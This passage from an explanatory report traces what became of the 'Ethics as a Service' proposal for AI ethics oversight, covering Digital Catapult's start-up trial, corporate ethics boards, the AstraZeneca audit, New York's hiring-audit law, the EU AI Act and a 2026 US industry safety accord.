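| Proven tools | A catalogue of existing tools, few of which anyone had tested |
| Public record of decisions | Anonymised findings and a few case studies; no reported duty on start-ups to publish |
| Audit of the whole company | None |
| Means of closing down a system | None |

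The negotiated code is the hardest part to assess. Morley and colleagues say the seven headings came partly from consulting practitioners and people affected by AI, but they don't say who these people were or what they changed. Digital Catapult's *Ethics Framework* says its drafters derived the headings from existing publications. Even if the drafters consulted widely, they produced a single code for companies in healthcare, retail and cyber security, rather than one that each company negotiated with the people its own product affects.

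The trial did not test the parts of the proposal that would constrain a company. No board audited a start-up, published a criticism of one or tried to stop a launch. Digital Catapult had some leverage because it controlled access to computing power that the start-ups badly needed, but it told them it would not use the consultations to remove anyone from the programme. The trial also did not show whether companies would pay for such a service, because the accelerator was free. It involved only British start-ups, so Floridi warned in his foreword to the 2020 report against generalising to larger organisations or other countries.

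### What became of it?

The accelerator closed in 2023 after 17 cohorts and more than 156 start-ups, according to Digital Catapult's *De-risking AI adoption and forging a vital support network for early-stage founders*. Digital Catapult later said that computing power had become cheaper and that the main difficulty was now putting AI to use. The accelerator's successors include BridgeAI, a government-funded programme that promotes AI in industries such as construction, farming and transport. BridgeAI's own accelerator has taken 24 start-ups and promises "responsible AI practices from day one".

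The committee's fate is less clear. Digital Catapult (2021) announced two new members that February, but the later account mentions it only in the past tense, and there seems to have been no announcement that it closed. The framework has an open licence, so anyone can still use it. Digital Catapult says its early ethics practices are now "standardised and scaled" across dozens of companies, but doesn't name the practices or the companies. It had also planned an Applied AI Ethics Hub to test tools and collect evidence on whether responsible AI pays. In April 2020 it was still waiting for funding for the full version, and the later accounts of the programme don't mention the hub.

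"Ethics as a Service" ended with a promise to study the scheme's benefits, drawbacks and practicalities as "our next task". *Operationalising AI ethics* came out five months later, but it covers what practitioners in general think and need, and doesn't evaluate the scheme. Morley and colleagues do not appear to have published the promised evaluation.

Digital Catapult's *Ethics upskilling and tool development for startups*, a short case study on the British government's website, says that without longer support the consultations "only create limited change". Advisers spent most of each session learning about the start-up's background, and companies left without guidance on how to fix the problems they had discussed. This criticism of one-off consultations doesn't necessarily apply to the deep dives, which provided a year of support.

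Digital Catapult replaced the consultations with workshops, peer mentoring and tools that start-ups use to assess themselves. One tool is a questionnaire that produces a label showing the state of a company's data ethics, which is close to the stamp of approval that Digital Catapult had resisted in 2020. The change also moved more of the work inside the start-ups, closer to the arrangement that the 2021 paper had called too flexible. Digital Catapult acknowledges that the new programme depends on participants being willing to take the tools seriously.

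## Have companies and governments adopted its parts?

Several companies and governments now use boards or audits like those in "Ethics as a Service", but they did not necessarily get the idea from the paper. Such boards and audits existed before 2021, and the paper drew on earlier proposals for them.

Morley and colleagues encouraged others to run partial or complete pilots and to report their successes and failures publicly. No company outside Digital Catapult is well known for doing so, though one could have run a pilot without publishing anything. None of the organisations discussed below combines an independent board, a code negotiated with the people it affects, a public record of design decisions and an audit of the whole company.

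### Who used the name?

The phrase "ethics as a service" is older than the paper. In August 2020, WIRED's *Google Offers to Help Others With the Tricky Ethics of AI* reported that Google's cloud division planned to advise customers on the ethics of their AI projects. It suggested that the plan, if it succeeded, could create a new buzzword, "EaaS". Google intended to start before the end of the year with training and advice on matters such as racial bias in image recognition. It might later audit customers' systems and charge for ethics advice.

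Brian Green of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University objected that a company that has to make money from AI may not be the best guide to restraining it. The Next Web's *Google says it’s going to sell ethics advice to AI companies* (2020) argued that customers would be paying for someone to blame if their systems turned out to be biased. Tracy Frey, who worked on AI strategy at Google Cloud, told WIRED that her team was trying to give advice without taking responsibility for customers' choices. Google and its customers could then have blamed each other when something went wrong.

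Google does not seem to have launched the paid service in the form WIRED described. Its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* concentrates on how the company reviews its own work. Google Cloud does offer a free two-hour course, *Responsible AI*, for organisations that want to put AI principles into practice. The course resembles the training Frey had in mind, but there is no clear sign that it resulted from the 2020 plan.

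Others have used similar names. ai.iliff, a group at the Iliff School of Theology in Denver, sells *Embedded Ethics as a Service*. Its advisers help a client's staff build ethical practices into their ordinary work. Its slogan begins "You can't outsource ethics". Morley and her co-authors would probably agree, since they also want employees to keep making ethical decisions. But the similar name and shared opinion don't show that ai.iliff based its service on the paper.

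### Outside boards with little power

Google had already tried an outside board, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which it announced in March 2019 to consider hard cases under its AI principles, such as face recognition. Floridi was one of the eight members. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, because employees and outsiders objected to its membership, particularly the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

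The council would have had little power even if it had lasted. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, note that its members were unpaid volunteers who would have met four times a year, and that Google's development teams could have ignored their recommendations.

Axon's board could also only advise, but in 2019 the company accepted its recommendation not to put face recognition on police body cameras. The board later voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of Taser drones. Weeks after that vote, in 2022, Axon made an announcement about the drones that led nine board members to resign.

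Axon paused the drone project within days. The members may have achieved more by resigning publicly than by voting, although many others had also criticised the plan. Axon followed the earlier advice on face recognition for a time, but in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could recognise faces on a watch list.

In October 2025, OpenAI set up a more recent board, the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. Its eight members, mostly specialists in mental health and in how people use technology, advise on how products such as ChatGPT affect users. OpenAI said it would remain responsible for its own decisions, so the council cannot block a launch. The council's job is also narrower than that of the board proposed in the paper, which would audit a company's conduct as a whole.

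### Insiders with a veto

Google's internal committees had much more power than its outside council. One committee at Google Cloud reviewed custom projects for customers, and another reviewed general products. The first had four senior executives, who all had to agree before a project could go ahead, and it passed disputes to a higher council. Google credits the two committees with a decision to stop developing custom AI for judging creditworthiness until it could reduce the risk of discrimination by gender or race.

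Kahn (2022), in *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’*, describes another case, in which a customer wanted software to judge how stressed support-line callers were from their breathing and tone of voice. Google turned the project down because of the danger of racial or ethnic bias. According to NDTV, executive panels made similar decisions at Microsoft, which restricted software that mimics voices, and at IBM, which rejected a client's request for an advanced face-recognition system.

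These committees could ask the validation question, whether a system should exist at all, and act on the answer. They are also examples of centralised responsibility, since all the work stayed inside the company. Most of the evidence about them comes from the companies, which have more reason to publicise the projects they refused than the doubtful ones they approved. A company can also change its own ethics code, as Google did in February 2025 when it removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms.

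### How to tell a serious board from a decorative one

Biddle and colleagues offer a way to judge such bodies from outside. They define ethics washing by what a company does, since outsiders can observe conduct more easily than motives. They then ask whether an ethics office has power, that is, whether it can get other parts of the organisation to do things they otherwise would not.

Their account of power comes from a 1971 theory of how departments gain influence inside organisations. An ethics office has power if it meets three conditions:

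- It helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, for example about how regulators or the public will react to a product.
- The organisation cannot easily replace it.
- It is central, so that its work connects with the work of other departments and closing it would quickly disrupt the organisation.

An investigator could ask whether projects need the office's approval, whether the office has ever refused it, and whether anyone can dismiss its members. Biddle and colleagues also want to know about budgets, staff numbers and agreements that stop employees from criticising the company. They argue that a company that advertises its ethics has a duty to answer these questions in good faith. If it doesn't, outsiders have some reason to suspect ethics washing, but they don't have proof of it.

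By these standards, Google's 2019 council was decorative, because the company could close it without affecting any product. The board proposed in "Ethics as a Service" would do better, because every team would have to follow its process. But the board could not refuse approval, and the company could presumably cancel the arrangement.

Axon's board is a harder case. It was not central, since Axon could lose most of the board's members and keep selling equipment, but its advice had kept face recognition off the company's cameras for years. Biddle and colleagues accept that a powerless office may do some good, but their example is an office that puts up posters about social responsibility, and Axon's board did considerably more than that. Their test is therefore better at showing whether a board could survive a conflict with management than whether it has ever changed anything.

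Even a powerful office may fail, because it may have too few staff, waive its rules when a deadline is close, or help cover up misconduct. Biddle and colleagues think an office is most likely to gain power when customers, governments or important people inside the company press the company to behave well. They admit such pressure is hard to sustain, and Ethics as a Service does not provide for any.

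### An ethics audit at AstraZeneca

Mökander and Floridi, who co-wrote "Ethics as a Service", later followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and went through an ethics audit of its use of AI (*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, 2022). Only 6% of the practitioners in the 2021 survey had used an external ethics audit, so there was little earlier experience to draw on.

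AstraZeneca's main difficulties with its ethics audit were those of running any large organisation, whereas most research on such audits had concerned what to measure and which software to use. The company had to apply the same standards across departments that usually made their own decisions. It had to decide which systems the audit should cover, which is hard when people disagree about what counts as AI. It also had to explain the new rules to staff and persuade them to change how they worked, and it struggled to measure whether any of this affected outcomes.

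The study shows that a multinational company can go through an ethics audit, which the work with start-ups at Digital Catapult couldn't show. It doesn't show that the audit made AstraZeneca's systems fairer or safer. The audit compared the company's conduct with AI principles it had published itself in 2020, rather than with a code that a board had negotiated with patients. The evidence also comes from a single company that volunteered and that funded the doctoral studentship of Mökander, one of the researchers.

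### New York's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, makes one kind of audit compulsory. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants that they use the tools.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. For the CV software in the earlier example, the ratio between the two groups would be 0.6. But the law sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish that ratio and keep using the software, although it might then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

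Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 13 notices to applicants and 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in the decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. The paper's title refers to the problem that outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no published audit has no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or is ignoring the law.

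The city has not done much better. In December 2025, auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office reported on the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. This is unsurprising, because applicants who never get a notice have no way of knowing that software rejected them.

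Legal requirements alone did not stop companies from choosing the convenient interpretation. Ethics as a Service lets the staff decide what fairness means. New York City set the formula itself, but employers there still decide whether it applies to them.

### From self-regulation to law

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, while "Ethics as a Service" was under review. The Act sets stricter requirements for riskier systems, and Morley and colleagues recommend the same approach for audits. But the Commission had already set out that approach in a white paper in February 2020.

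In his essay *The End of an Era*, published later in 2021, Floridi argued that the era of self-regulation in the digital industry was over and that hard law had to replace it. This seems to conflict with the voluntary scheme he had co-written a few months earlier. The two are compatible if companies use the scheme to decide what they should do beyond their legal duties, which is the role Floridi had long given ethics. But the scheme then depends on a law to deal with companies that would otherwise refuse to take part.

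The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. Bans on a few uses, including most software that infers employees' emotions at work, have applied since February 2025. Duties for the makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, followed that August. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

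Who checks a high-risk system before it goes on sale depends on what it does:

- For hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses, the company that makes the system assesses it. No outside body has to take part.
- For biometric systems, such as face recognition, the maker may assess its own system if it fully follows official European technical standards. Otherwise it needs a "notified body", an organisation that a government has authorised to carry out such checks.
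- For AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices, the same outside body also checks the AI.

The start-up with the CV software would therefore assess its own work, much as it would under the arrangement that Morley and colleagues considered too flexible. But it would also have to keep technical records and monitor the system in use. A national authority could demand the records, fine the company and order it to withdraw the software, a power that nobody has under Ethics as a Service.

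However, the Act does not require the start-up to negotiate a code with job-seekers or to publish its reasons for choosing one definition of fairness over another. Those parts of the proposal would still add something for a company that fully complied with the Act.

### The auditors due by the end of 2026

The United States has taken a more voluntary route. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed a one-page accord on AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as turning industry self-regulation into official policy after an alarming series of safety failures. Trump called it "morally binding" and likened it to a constitution. Morley and colleagues had also compared AI principles to a constitution, and the comparison has the same weakness here, because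 the accord creates no court or regulator to enforce its terms.

Each company promised four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes from the document. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator checks the monitoring again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

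The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). They also promised minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

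| | Ethics as a Service | The 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | A standing board from several disciplines | An auditor or evaluator working with each company |
| Standards | A code negotiated with the people it affects | Each company's internal standards |
| Subject of the audit | The whole company's conduct | Whether safety controls work, in areas such as hacking and biological or chemical threats |
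| Who receives the findings | Not stated | A committee of the company's directors |
| Power to stop a system | Required, but given to nobody | Not part of the auditor's task |

The accord is much narrower. It does not list fairness among the areas it covers, so an auditor could approve every safety control at a company whose models discriminate against job applicants. The people the models affect have no part in setting the standards.

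It may be stronger in one respect, because the auditor reports to directors, who can overrule managers and stop a launch, while the board in the paper has nobody to report to. But an "independent" director is normally independent only of management, and she still has a duty to the company, which is the conflict of interest that Morley and colleagues wanted outsiders to avoid.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the accord but called it only "a start", and the text leaves room for future laws or regulations. For now, the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, before its auditor has examined anything.
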